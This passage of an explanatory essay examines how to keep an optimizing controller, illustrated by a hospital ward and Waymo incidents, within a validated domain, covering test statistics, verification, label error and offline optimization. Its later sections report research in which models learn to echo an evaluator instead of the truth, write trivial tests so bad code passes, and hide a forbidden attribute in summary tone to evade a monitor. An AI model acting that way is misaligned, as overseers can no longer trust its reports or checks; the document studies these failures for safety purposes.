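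In both cases the company knew about the hazard and had already changed its software or service, but the problem came back. A flood or a construction zone is also much easier to define than a change in what a patient wants.

The most reassuring example is Waymo's decision to suspend service in the San Francisco Bay Area before storms arrived in late November (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026). A hospital could likewise switch off its controller before a forecast heatwave, while the ward is still at 22 degrees.

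### What to do after an exit

Once the ward has left the domain, the controller can stop, try to return, or ask a person. Stopping is the usual choice for vehicles, but it isn't always safe. *Automated vehicles* (2026) emphasises that a vehicle isn't necessarily in an acceptable state after completing a minimal risk manoeuvre.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed why it matters to keep the physical world within the tested domain. Waymo designed its taxis to treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant for confirmation first. Waymo (2026) told California's regulator that requests rose far above their usual volume at about 5 p.m., and that some taxis stood at intersections waiting for an answer. It suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., its 829 vehicles in the affected area made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes.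 Not all of these stops were related to traffic lights, and over 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself.

But standing still caused harm. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reported that stopped taxis delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. SFMTA, the city's transport agency, counted three cases in which vehicles affected the fire department's response, but cautioned that the city's records are incomplete.

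Asking a person works well when requests are rare and independent, but a power cut causes many at once. If 20 patients each need a decision that takes a nurse five minutes, the last one waits 100 minutes. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests and a way to mark a whole area as blacked out, so that its vehicles ask less often. A nurse could also make one decision for the whole ward. People also make mistakes. Markey's office describes a Waymo taxi that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The companies had all claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice.

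Returning to the domain is best when there is a known way back. At 26 degrees, with a drift of at most 1, full cooling brings the ward at least 1 degree closer to the domain at each step, so it is back within two steps. If the controller simply stopped, the ward might get even warmer. The controller should use the thermometer to guide the return and ignore the detector, because nobody has tested the detector at 26 degrees.

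For anything more complicated than cooling a room, a return policy needs data from outside the domain, which a cautious controller doesn't collect. *Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in robots that learn to imitate an expert. Let κ be the largest density ratio between the states a robot visits after a disturbance and those it visits normally. The paper shows that the average error of the robot's model after the disturbance is at most κ times the normal average. If the disturbance leads to states the robot never visits normally, there is no such limit.

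Chen and colleagues add a second policy that explores during training. It takes over for 150 of every 500 steps and looks for unfamiliar states from which the main policy is likely to recover. This improved performance and robustness in simulated tasks. Hospital staff could do something similar by making unusual but easily reversible changes for a night, such as rearranging the beds, and testing the detector while the controller isn't optimizing anything. However, their method relies on the robot's own model to predict which states are recoverable, and a hospital would want a doctor to judge that.

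Stopping the controller also means something different for each device on the ward. The lights can stay as they are, but a drip should continue at the rate a doctor last prescribed, and the heating should go back to an ordinary thermostat. Nurses have to be able to take over everything else. If the controller sends half the nurses to other wards because the night is quiet, the ward may still look ordinary, but there is no longer a safe way to switch the controller off. A filter that checks for a backup plan before every action would have to block that reassignment.

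## Certifying the detector within the domain

A controller that never leaves the domain can still do harm if the detector is wrong inside it. When a hospital calls its detector "validated", it may be making any of three claims:

- The detector rarely errs on nights drawn at random.
- The detector makes no large error on any night in the domain.
- The labels that testers compare the detector with are correct.

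Enough tests can support a claim about the detector's average performance, but a claim about every night needs a proof, because testers can't test them all. Both claims depend on the accuracy of the labels, which can't be checked directly because no instrument measures what a patient wants.

### How many clean tests an error rate takes

Suppose the detector badly misreads a fraction p of ordinary nights. If testers check n nights at random, they find no error with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. They can rule out a rate of p or higher at 95% confidence once this probability is down to 5%, which takes

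n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

clean tests. About 3,000 clean tests therefore support an error rate below 1 in 1,000, and about 3 million support a rate below 1 in a million. A series of tests with one error in it has to run to about 4,700 to support 1 in 1,000.

Even after 3 million clean tests, a detector could have an error rate of 1 in a million. In a domain of a billion equally likely states, that would mean 1,000 misread states, and just one of them could mislead a controller that picks the highest-scoring state.

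The confidence level also doesn't say how long the good record will last. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate this for an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate. After a time t₀ without failure, the probability of a further time t without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

So after 3,000 clean nights, the probability that the next 3,000 will all be clean is 1/2, and the probability that the next 30,000 will be is 1/11. An observer who wants to conclude much more must start with a strong belief that the detector is good. That belief might come from the record of the method used to produce the detector. If the method has worked for ten other hospitals without a failure, similar reasoning gives a probability of 11/12 that it will work again. Littlewood and Strigini consider such estimates optimistic, because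 a new product may differ from the old ones in some way that matters. They also find that combining a good record with clean tests improves the result only modestly.

Aircraft software has to meet far stricter requirements. In their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take 10 billion hours on average, or more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still take 114 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that such testing can hardly demonstrate reliability this high.

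The ward's numbers are smaller, but one ward would still need about 8,200 years to collect 3 million nights, and 1,000 wards would need about eight. Butler and Finelli mention an exception for systems that act rarely, because testers may be able to run them much faster than they run in practice. If each test took a tenth of a second, 3 million tests would take three and a half days. But someone also has to check whether each answer is right, and a nurse who talks to the patients for an hour per test would need 3 million hours.

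Testers can also correct the detector whenever they find an error, but with diminishing returns. In Littlewood and Strigini's data from testing a command and control system, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Frequent faults show up first, so the faults left after each correction are rarer. In a detector, the remaining errors are those that random tests miss but a determined search may find. A correction can also introduce a new error, so the testers can't simply count the error-free nights from before it.

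### The test budget of a quantilizer

A quantilizer, which samples from the best-scoring fraction q of ordinary choices, makes no choice more than 1/q times as likely as the nurses do. To keep the risk of a badly misread choice below r, the detector's error rate on ordinary choices therefore has to be below q·r. The number of clean tests is

n ≈ 3 / (q·r)

For a risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice, the budget looks like this:

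| q | Error rate on ordinary choices | Clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no optimization) | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | 3 million |
| 0.001 | 1 in 10 million | 30 million |

The chance of at least one bad misreading in a year is up to 3.6%, even with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per choice and just one choice a night.

The hospital can support the same figure with fewer tests by checking only schedules that the quantilizer could choose, because errors on the ones it discards do no harm. With q = 0.01, a computer could draw 3 million schedules and rank them by predicted reading, and the staff could then carry out and check only the top 30,000. If they find no errors, the risk per choice is below 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence.

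Needing fewer tests has two drawbacks. First, the result holds only for that score and that q, whereas 3 million clean tests on ordinary nights cover every way of selecting choices that respects the cap of 100. Second, the staff must try the selected schedules on real patients. If the true risk is 1 in 10,000, the 30,000 trials will include three bad nights on average. Testing on ordinary nights adds no such harm, because those nights would have happened anyway.

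Either way, the hospital depends on the cap. Littlewood and Strigini warned that test cases must be statistically representative of actual use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. The quantilizer avoids this problem because its use differs from the tests by at most a known factor, 1/q.

### Error margins for choices the controller makes

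The hospital could use conformal prediction, as in the wing study, to put an error margin around each reading instead of counting bad misreadings. The method's guarantee fails if an optimizer picks the new cases, but a designer who knows how the optimizer picks can restore it by weighting each held-out case. The weight is the case's probability density under the controller divided by its density in the held-out data.

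For a quantilizer with q = 0.01, the weight is 100 for nights in the top 1% and zero for all others, so the method sets the margin using the top 1% alone. Suppose the hospital has 10,000 labelled nights, about 100 of them in the top 1%, and the detector's error is below 0.02 on 95% of the 10,000. To cover the controller's next choice with 95% probability, the margin must be at least the 96th smallest error among those 100 nights. That error may well be 0.15, since nights that the detector overestimates tend to be in the top 1%.

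A hundred nights also can't support coverage above about 99%. For 99.99%, the hospital would need 9,999 labelled nights from the top 1%, or about a million ordinary nights. If the controller always takes the single best choice, all the weight falls on a case that nobody has labelled, and the margin becomes infinite.

The calculation is harder if the controller learns from each night, because its next choice then depends on earlier results. In *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024), Prinster, Stanton and colleagues proved that a valid margin exists in principle for any such sequence. The general calculation is far too slow to use, but they derived practical versions for some systems that choose their own data. In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster, Han and colleagues used similar weights for a monitor that raises an alarm when new cases no longer fit the expected shift,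 while limiting false alarms. On the ward, such an alarm would come only after some of the unexpected nights had happened.

### Rare errors can be close to most nights

Even if a detector misclassifies only one in a million states in the domain, almost every state can be close to a misclassified one when there are thousands of features. With two or three features, the misclassified states are often in a remote corner of the domain.

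Suppose again that a night has many independent features, each normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The detector misreads a night only if a particular weighted sum of the features, scaled to have standard deviation 1, exceeds 4.75. This happens about once in a million nights. On half of all nights the sum is above zero, so those nights are within 4.75 of the misread region. That distance stays the same however many features there are, but the typical distance between two ordinary nights grows with the number of features and is about 141 when there are 10,000.

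If all the features have equal weight, the controller could move an average night into the misread region by shifting each of the 10,000 features by 0.0475 standard deviations, which is too small a change to notice in any single feature.

Other shapes of error region don't help. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that for any region with a probability of one in a million, at least half of all nights are within 4.75 of it. Lowering the error rate helps little, since a rate of one in a billion only raises the distance to 6.0. If a membership test based on distance is loose enough to admit a new ordinary night, which may be more than 100 from any tested one, it also leaves plenty of room to reach the misread nights.

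*Adversarial Spheres*, a 2018 paper by Gilmer and colleagues, reports such errors. They trained a network to distinguish points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other. The network made no mistakes on 20 million random points, which supports an error rate below about 1 in 7 million. But a search that adjusted points step by step found points on the spheres that the network misclassified.

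The ward is less extreme than this model because its features depend on each other and the controller can't move most of them freely. A nearby error may also lower the reading, in which case optimization wouldn't push the controller toward it. But a low error rate doesn't show that the errors are far away.

### Proving a bound for every input

Formal verification can do what random tests can't, which is to establish something about every input in a stated range. Take a tiny network that estimates how uncomfortable a temperature T is:

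discomfort = max(0, T − 21) + max(0, 21 − T)

Suppose the hospital wants a proof that this sum never exceeds 4 between 18 and 24 degrees. A verifier first bounds the two terms separately. Each is between 0 and 3, so their sum is at most 6, which is too loose. The verifier then splits the range at 21 degrees. The first term is zero below 21 and the second is zero above it, so the sum is at most 3 in both halves. This proves the bound for every temperature in the range, including those nobody has tested.

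Each max is a unit that is either on or off, so a network with k units has up to 2ᵏ combinations. The standard example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advice came from a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small networks to replace it. Each network takes five numbers, which describe the position and heading of the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

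With 300 units per network, there are up to 10⁹⁰ on/off combinations, but a verifier can rule out most of them many at a time. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. One was that the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. They proved many of the properties, found counterexamples to some, and ran out of time on others.

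Newer tools are much faster and can handle image classifiers with millions of parameters, but usually only for very small changes to a single picture. A network that processes hours of video from a ward is much harder to verify. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that verifying flight computers is feasible only if engineers design the system for it. On the ward, the same argument favours a small detector that takes a few meaningful measurements as inputs, even if a larger network would be more accurate on average.

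Another obstacle, besides speed, is that the hospital has to write down what it wants to prove. The ACAS Xu properties are statements about distances, angles and speeds. The hospital wants to prove that the reading is within 0.02 of how far the patients have what they want, but nobody can turn that into a statement about the detector's inputs without a formula for wants. Littlewood and Strigini similarly point out that any proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and the real product may not match the description.

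Some useful properties don't need such a formula. The hospital could try to prove that a higher dose of sedative never raises the reading if all other inputs stay the same. It could also try to prove that the reading changes by at most 0.01 within a small range around each tested night, which would rule out thin spikes near those nights. However, bounding the error near a tested night also requires a limit on how quickly the true value can change. For example, if a slightly higher dose turns sleep into paralysis, the patient is much worse off, but the reading provably stays almost the same.

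### Labels that nobody can check

For ACAS Xu, engineers could look up the intended advice in the original table, but the ward has no such table. The best label is usually what a patient says the next morning or what an experienced nurse concludes, and either can be wrong. Rajcic and Søgaard mention a therapist who explains to a client that she is really looking for recognition. If the therapist is right, the client's account of what she wants would have been the wrong label.

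Mistakes in the labels limit what tests can show, even if they are unrelated to the detector's mistakes. Suppose the detector is perfect and nurses misjudge one night in 1,000. In 3 million tests, the detector will appear to make about 3,000 errors. The hospital would have to investigate every disagreement using a method more reliable than the nurses' judgment, which it may not have.

Mistakes that the nurses and the detector share are worse, because a night when both make the same mistake counts as a clean test. Three million clean tests therefore support only the claim that the detector disagrees with the nurses less than once in a million nights.

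Whether something is a moral patient is even harder to label. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would ask for water in the same words as the person. People who think the simulation can suffer and people who think it can't both expect this, so the request doesn't help decide who is right.

### When the detector learns the nurse's judgement

Even perfect labels may not be enough. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things its developers can't observe. They model this with a causal graph of chance events, the system's answer and the training score. The developers can't directly reward an answer for matching a latent variable, meaning one they can't observe, so the score depends on an evaluator's best guess. Friedl and colleagues call an answer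 truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is what the system considers most likely.

On the ward, the latent variable could be whether a patient is in pain. The evaluator is a nurse, and the detector scores a point whenever its report matches her judgement.

Suppose first that the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. She judges every quiet patient to be comfortable, but 10% of quiet patients are in pain, and the detector can recognize them by their pulse. It would lose points for reporting their pain, so the highest-scoring policy is to report "comfortable". Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that always maximizes the training score is dishonest. They call such a system an *evaluation simulator*, because it reports what the evaluator will conclude. Random mistakes need not have this effect,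 since the detector can't predict them.

Their impossibility theorem concerns an evaluator who makes no mistakes at all during training. Applied to the ward, the argument runs as follows:

1. Under all training conditions the nurse is right. "Report the truth" and "report what the nurse will conclude" therefore lead to the same answers and the same score.
2. Under some other condition she would be wrong, for example if a new drug paralysed patients without relieving their pain.
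3. A detector that reports what the nurse will conclude under every condition gets a perfect score in training.
4. If the training method has no preference among detectors with perfect scores, it may produce this one.

More labels from the same conditions don't help, because both rules fit all of them. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a system that learns to judge computer code from an engineer's labels, all of which are correct. Later, the system has to judge code whose faults are too subtle for the engineer to notice. It will find these faults if it learned to recognise correct code, but miss them if it learned to predict the engineer's labels.

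The theorem shows that training on behaviour can't guarantee an honest system, but it doesn't show how likely a dishonest one is. Real training methods are biased, often towards simpler rules, and "is in pain" may or may not be simpler than "looks comfortable to this nurse". Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback that uses the system's internals as well as its answers. They also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same variables, which makes the problem easier than it would be for an unfamiliar kind of mind. Their result about predictable mistakes also requires that the system's answers affect only its score. This is true when a detector labels recordings, but no longer true once a controller acts on the detector's reports.

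Restricting the domain is a partial answer to the impossibility theorem. The two rules give different reports only where the nurse would be wrong. If the controller stays within conditions where nurses judge correctly, it doesn't matter which rule the detector learned. Banning the paralysing drug prevents the failure in the example. But the hospital then has to know where its nurses judge correctly, and it can't learn this from their labels. The restriction also does nothing about predictable mistakes the nurses already make on tested nights.

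### Toy worlds with known agents

In a simulated world, the designer writes the agent's program and therefore knows its goal, as with a mouse programmed to look for cheese. Labeling the tests takes no extra work, so it is easy to run 3 million of them.

Toy worlds also let researchers prove things about a measure before anyone uses it on a patient. MacDermott and colleagues prove that their score is zero for any goal that a system can't affect, so a detector built on it would report that a completely paralysed patient wants nothing. They also prove that doubling every value in the utility function leaves the score unchanged. The score therefore can't show whether one patient wants company more than another does, and a controller would need that comparison to divide a nurse's time between them.

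A good result in a toy world is much weaker evidence than a bad one. The tests support a low error rate only for the worlds the designer generated, and a hospital ward isn't sampled from those worlds. Rajcic and Søgaard use the philosopher Emily Sullivan's term "link uncertainty" for doubts about how well a simulation represents the real situation. Butler and Finelli describe a similar asymmetry in software testing, where feasible experiments can refute a model of rare failures but never confirm it. A hospital therefore can't approve a detector just because it finds the mouse, though it can reject one that doesn't. Also, no toy world contains a being that everyone agrees is a moral patient.

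### Agreement among methods

Another reply is to build several detectors and trust them when they agree. Suppose three detectors each misread one night in 1,000, and the hospital goes with the majority. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on the same night with probability

3p² − 2p³ ≈ 3 in a million

If detectors failed independently, several modestly reliable ones could together be very reliable. But Butler and Finelli object that testing cannot establish this independence. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 10 million hours. After 100 years of testing, the engineers would most likely see no joint failure. They might then assume independence and conclude that the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is.

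Experiments suggest that independence is a bad assumption. Butler and Finelli report a study by Knight and Leveson, who had 27 versions of a program written and ran them on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even if the programming teams work separately, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails, the input is probably a hard one, so the others are more likely to fail too.

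On the ward, the hard inputs may be motionless patients. Suppose they make up 1% of cases, and each detector misreads 10% of them and nothing else. Each detector is still wrong once in 1,000 cases. But even if the detectors' errors on motionless patients are independent, a majority of the three is wrong about once in 3,600 cases, compared with once in 330,000 if their errors were independent across all cases. A controller that seeks high readings could raise the error rate further by producing more motionless patients.

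Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they rely on different data. A detector based on behaviour, another based on blood tests, and a conversation the next morning are less likely to fail together than three networks trained on the same nurse's labels, which could all learn to repeat her mistakes.

### Tests by intervention

The most informative tests involve changing something and observing what follows. Rajcic and Søgaard cite the psychologists Heyes and Dickinson, who argue that only strict laboratory tests can reveal intentions in animals, and that approaching food is weak evidence of them. In a common test, a rat learns to press a lever for a certain food, and the experimenter then lets it eat its fill of that food. If the rat then presses less, it was probably pressing for the food, and if it presses as much as before, the pressing was probably a habit.

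The same approach can narrow down what a patient wants. Suppose he keeps reaching for the water jug, and a nurse gives him fluid through a drip until his thirst is gone. If he stops reaching, he probably wanted relief from thirst. If he continues, he may want the water itself, or something to hold.

Some finer distinction always remains, as with the mouse and its cheese. For a restricted controller, however, a distinction matters only if the two possibilities call for different permitted choices. If the controller may relieve thirst only by bringing water, and not by giving a drug that abolishes it, then "wants water" and "wants relief" lead to the same choice, and the hospital doesn't need to find out which label is correct. A narrower domain leaves its testers fewer such questions to settle.

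Interventions can also reveal whether a detector has learned the nurse's judgement. A volunteer could write down privately that she is going to be cold, take off her blanket under the sheet, and lie still so that the nurse judges her to be comfortable. A detector that reports "cold" hasn't simply learned to predict the nurse. The impossibility theorem requires training to leave out conditions like this one, and each such trial leaves one fewer of them out. But the investigator who reads the volunteer's note is now the evaluator, and the theorem applies to any condition under which the investigator would be wrong.

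Tests like these work because everyone accepts that the volunteer can feel cold. A robot pet could pass the lever test if its programmer gave it a store of charge to fill and a way to predict what fills it, but passing would not convince people who doubt that it can suffer. For such a being, the hospital can certify at most that the detector correctly applies a stated definition of "moral patient", which people have to choose on other grounds.

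## What the restriction costs in performance

Keeping the controller inside the validated domain means giving up whatever good lies outside it. If V is the true value of a state, the cost of the restriction is

cost = (highest V among all reachable states) − (highest V inside the domain)

An overcautious membership test causes a separate loss, because it rejects some states that are in the validated domain. In the ward example, the patients lost 0.10 to the restriction and up to 0.04 to the detector's error. If the test also rejects the best validated states, and the best state it admits is worth 0.82 instead of 0.85, the patients lose another 0.03.

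Staff can reduce the performance lost to the restriction itself only by testing the detector under new conditions. Reducing the loss from overcaution requires a better membership test, and staff can estimate that loss by examining a sample of rejected nights. Overcaution matters less when there are many good states. If ten states are almost equally good and the test wrongly rejects each with a probability of 30%, independently of the others, it rejects all ten about six times in a million. If there is only one good state, the controller loses it 30% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, though, because a test with no data from the garden will reject every night there.

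The best reachable state is also a hard standard to meet, because nobody knows which state it is. The unrestricted controller in the ward example didn't reach it either. It picked a state that scored 1.0 but was worth 0, so the restricted controller did better by at least 0.81.

### Designs chosen from a fixed dataset

Nobody has measured how much performance this restriction loses for a detector of wants. The nearest measurements come from offline optimization, in which a program has to propose better designs using only a fixed set of past designs and their measured results. The usual benchmark, Design-Bench, includes five tasks: an ant-like robot, a four-legged robot called D'Kitty, a superconducting material, and DNA sequences of length 8 and 10 that should bind strongly to a protein. The datasets leave out the best known designs, so a program has to go beyond its data to find them.

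The simplest method fits a model to the data and then adjusts a design step by step in whichever direction the model's prediction rises. This is gradient ascent, and it tends to end at designs that the model overrates. Conservative objective models (COMs), which Trabucco and colleagues introduced in 2021, change how the model learns. During training, the program runs gradient ascent on the current model to see where a search would go, and then minimizes

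(average squared error on the data) + α · (average prediction where the search goes − average prediction on the data)

The second term lowers the predictions for designs that the search reaches but the data don't support. The search can still select an unfamiliar design, but only if its prediction remains high enough after the reduction. The reduction also applies to unfamiliar designs that are excellent, so a larger α makes the search safer but more likely to miss them.

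*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares 25 methods on these tasks. Its method, UGTL, arranges past designs into sequences that gradually improve and trains a model to continue them. *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Lyu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the same benchmark to test DAR, which learns to rank high-scoring designs above the rest instead of predicting their exact scores. CMA-ES is an evolutionary search on a fitted model, with no penalty for unfamiliar designs. In the table, 0 and 1 are the scores of the worst and best designs in the full dataset, and each score is the best of 128 proposals, averaged over repeated runs.

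| Task | Best design in the data | CMA-ES | Gradient ascent | COMs | DAR | UGTL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.565 | 1.712 | 0.273 | 0.916 | 0.941 | 0.958 |
| D'Kitty | 0.884 | 0.725 | 0.853 | 0.949 | 0.959 | 0.955 |
| Superconductor | 0.400 | 0.463 | 0.510 | 0.460 | 0.506 | 0.535 |
| DNA, length 8 | 0.439 | 0.944 | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.988 | 0.956 |
| DNA, length 10 | 0.467 | 0.641 | 0.646 | 0.644 | 0.686 | 0.674 |

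On the ant robot, COMs did much better than the best design in the data and gradient ascent did much worse. The 0.64 gap between them was COMs' largest lead on any task. Gradient ascent's largest lead was 0.05, on the superconductor, and it also beat COMs on the DNA tasks by 0.016 and 0.002. COMs still beat the best design in the data on all five tasks, so caution didn't prevent improvement.

Restricting an optimizer can lower its performance. CMA-ES, which searches without restriction, averaged 1.712 on the ant robot, far above anything in the full dataset, although its scores varied enormously between runs (the standard deviation was 0.754). This was the only one of the five tasks on which it did so well, and on D'Kitty it did worse than the best design in the data.

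The benchmark also makes risky methods look better than they would on a hospital ward. The researchers test all 128 robots a method proposes and keep the best, so a method with one excellent robot and 127 useless ones gets a high score. A hospital can't try 128 proposals on its patients, one per night, and ignore every night but the best.

### When good designs are too far from the data

Lyu and colleagues study how often a model ranks a nearly optimal design below a clearly worse one. They prove an upper bound on this ranking error, which in simplified form is

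ranking error ≤ (ranking error on the data) + (terms for model complexity and sample size) + L · (d + c)

Here d is the average distance from the nearly optimal designs to the data, L limits how quickly the model's ranking loss can change with distance, and c accounts for the remaining differences between the data and those designs. More data of the same kind reduces the sample-size term but leaves d unchanged.

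They conclude that when d is large, no offline method can avoid overoptimistic predictions. Their theorem doesn't establish this, because it only gives an upper bound on the error, and the error can be small even when the bound is large. One of their experiments shows that extrapolation can work. They trained models on only the worst 60% of points sampled from the Branin function, a standard test function that has three equally high peaks in the form they used. The DAR model recovered all three peaks, while a model trained to minimize squared error blurred them and largely missed one. Ranking errors still became more common as they included designs farther from the data.

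Qian and colleagues describe stronger negative results, which Balkanski, Singer and others proved. They concern three kinds of problem: covering as many elements as possible with a limited number of sets, minimizing functions with diminishing returns, and minimizing convex (bowl-shaped) functions. For each kind, there are families of functions with all of these properties:

- A learner can predict almost every value well from a moderate number of random samples.
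- Someone who can query the function directly can find a good solution efficiently.
- No method can reliably find a good solution from a moderate number of samples alone.

For one such family of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, no method that relies on random samples can guarantee a result much less than 1/2 above the minimum. The best solution depends on how the variables are grouped, and the samples reveal too little about the part of the grouping that matters.

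As a cruder example, suppose a night on the ward combines 40 measures, each either on or off. One of the roughly 1.1 trillion combinations is worth 1.0, and all the others are worth 0.5. A model that always predicts 0.5 is almost perfectly accurate, but a million recorded nights will almost certainly not include the best combination.

In such cases the restriction doesn't reduce performance, because an unrestricted controller with the same records could find the excellent night only by luck. The restriction does so only when the controller could have recognized a good state outside the domain, for instance because the pattern of values continues there, as it did on the Branin function.

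Qian and colleagues also prove that, for some problems, a model only needs to be accurate at the options the search algorithm evaluates. Suppose a controller chooses ten measures out of 100, one at a time, and always adds the one with the best predicted result. Suppose also that adding a measure never hurts but helps less when more are already in place. With exact predictions, this procedure achieves at least 65% of the best possible result. If the predictions are within 1% of the truth at every combination the controller evaluates, their formula guarantees 59%, and with errors of up to 5%, 42%.

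In this example, the controller evaluates only 955 combinations, although there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten measures. This suggests that a detector of wants needs checking on far fewer states than the whole domain contains. Staff could record which states the controller evaluates and check the detector on those. But correcting the detector can lead the controller to evaluate different states, which then need checking too. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that UGTL is only inspired by the theorem and doesn't verify its conditions.

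Lyu and colleagues' emphasis on ranking also applies to the hospital. A detector can reverse the order of two nights whose true values differ by 0.2 only if it is wrong by at least 0.1 on one of them, so a somewhat inaccurate detector can still lead the controller to a good night. The size of the performance loss doesn't carry over. The benchmark withholds the best designs on purpose, whereas a hospital's records may already contain many nights that are close to the best anyone could have. The benchmark also has a correct score for every proposal, while the hospital has only the judgements of patients and nurses.

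### What AI developers expect to lose

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out Google DeepMind's strategy against misalignment. The strategy starts with amplified oversight, which uses AI systems to help people judge an output as well as they could if they understood all of the system's reasons for it. In a debate, for example, two copies of a system point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. The evidence the researchers review is mixed. Two early studies with human debaters found no significant improvement in the judges' accuracy, and a later one found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled humans but not when they were GPT-4, a model from 2023.

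Restricting an optimizer to tested states rules out solutions that nobody has used before, which better oversight needn't do. A company that sells general-purpose AI to do new things therefore has more to lose from the restriction than a hospital that wants its patients to sleep well. Better oversight could also help the hospital, since it would give testers better labels and let them validate more states.

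In experiments reported in *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) found that a related restriction can seem to reduce performance more than it does. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent for the later results of its actions, so the agent can learn multi-step strategies that no person understands. MONA trains the agent to maximize only the reward for its next step, which includes an overseer's opinion of how useful that step will be later. The agent can still follow long plans, but only if each step makes sense to the overseer. This restricts the agent to understandable plans rather than to states where a detector has been tested.

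In one experiment, a language model first wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not whether they covered the whole task. With ordinary training, the model learned to write very simple tests that even bad code could pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by separate tests it never saw. Anyone who looked only at the training score would have concluded that the restriction made the model worse.

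In another experiment, a model had to summarize a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decide whether to approve the loan. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. The ordinary model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries, which a monitor failed to catch. The MONA model scored about as high as is possible without using nationality. The ordinary model scored higher because it used nationality, which the designers had forbidden.

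MONA does give up some performance, however. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo's move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, which top players took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. MONA would make it difficult or impossible to learn such a move, because nobody could have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they think these systems can't yet do enough harm to justify the loss. They do want developers to study it before far more capable systems exist.

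Farquhar and colleagues also assess two simpler restrictions. Limiting an agent to well-understood environments, such as games, is often a good idea, but developers don't build advanced agents for such environments. Limiting an agent to low-risk actions is sensible too, for instance when it manages a data centre's workload and is allowed to do anything within a safe range. But this works only if people know which actions are dangerous and there are few ways to bring about any given outcome.

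The ward meets the first condition better than the second. Doctors know which doses are dangerous, but there are many ways to make a patient quiet. It therefore matters which states the controller's actions lead to, and restricting the actions alone is not enough.

### A range in which less optimization does better

Marklund and colleagues give a theoretical reason to accept a limit on performance. They compare three levels of optimization. The status quo is the best average result that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or people's preferences. Full optimization finds the policy with the highest score. Between them is a constrained agent that starts from the policies that are equally good at the status quo level and gives each one a weight proportional to

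e^(λ · expected score)

where λ is the optimization pressure. A policy outside this starting group keeps a probability of zero, however high its score.

According to Goldilocks' law, some score containing very little information and some value of λ together beat the status quo on average. The proof assumes that there are finitely many policies and outcomes, and that the starting policies sometimes differ in how good they really are.

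The claim that full optimization does worse than the status quo comes from a bound on how much information a safe score needs. The claim applies if the score has less information than that bound requires and the values of different outcomes (or groups of similar outcomes) are independent of each other and of what the agent can bring about. When the assumptions of both theorems hold, there is a range in which a constrained agent does better than both the status quo and full optimization.

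The improvement may be tiny. Suppose a ward can use one of two care routines that look equally good in advance, but one is worth 0.7 and the other 0.5. Picking one at random gives 0.6 on average. A score that favours the better routine 60% of the time contains only about 0.03 bits of information and raises the average to at most 0.62. The theorem also doesn't specify which λ to use, or guarantee that the designer's score is one of those that help.

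The theorem supports restricting the choice of policies, which isn't quite the same as keeping the ward in tested states. The two are nearly the same if the starting group consists of ordinary ways to run the ward and these lead to states in which people have tested the detector.

### Beings the detector cannot read

A restriction on a robot designer rules out some good robots, but a restriction based on wants can also harm particular people. Suppose a ward has 20 patients and the detector can read 19 of them. It can't read the last patient, who has a rare neurological condition, so the controller leaves him out of the score. At first the 19 have a true value of 0.60 each and he has 0.40. The controller then moves some of his nursing time to the others, who rise to 0.80 while he falls to 0.20. The average over all 20 rises from 0.59 to 0.77, even though the patient who was already worst off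 has lost half of what he had.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, under their assumptions, optimization drives every attribute that the objective omits to its minimum. The wants of a patient the detector can't read are such an attribute, so we should expect an optimizer to leave them unmet. The hospital can limit the damage by reserving the patient's usual share of nursing time and letting the nurses decide how to use it, but he still gets none of the improvement that the controller brings to everyone else.

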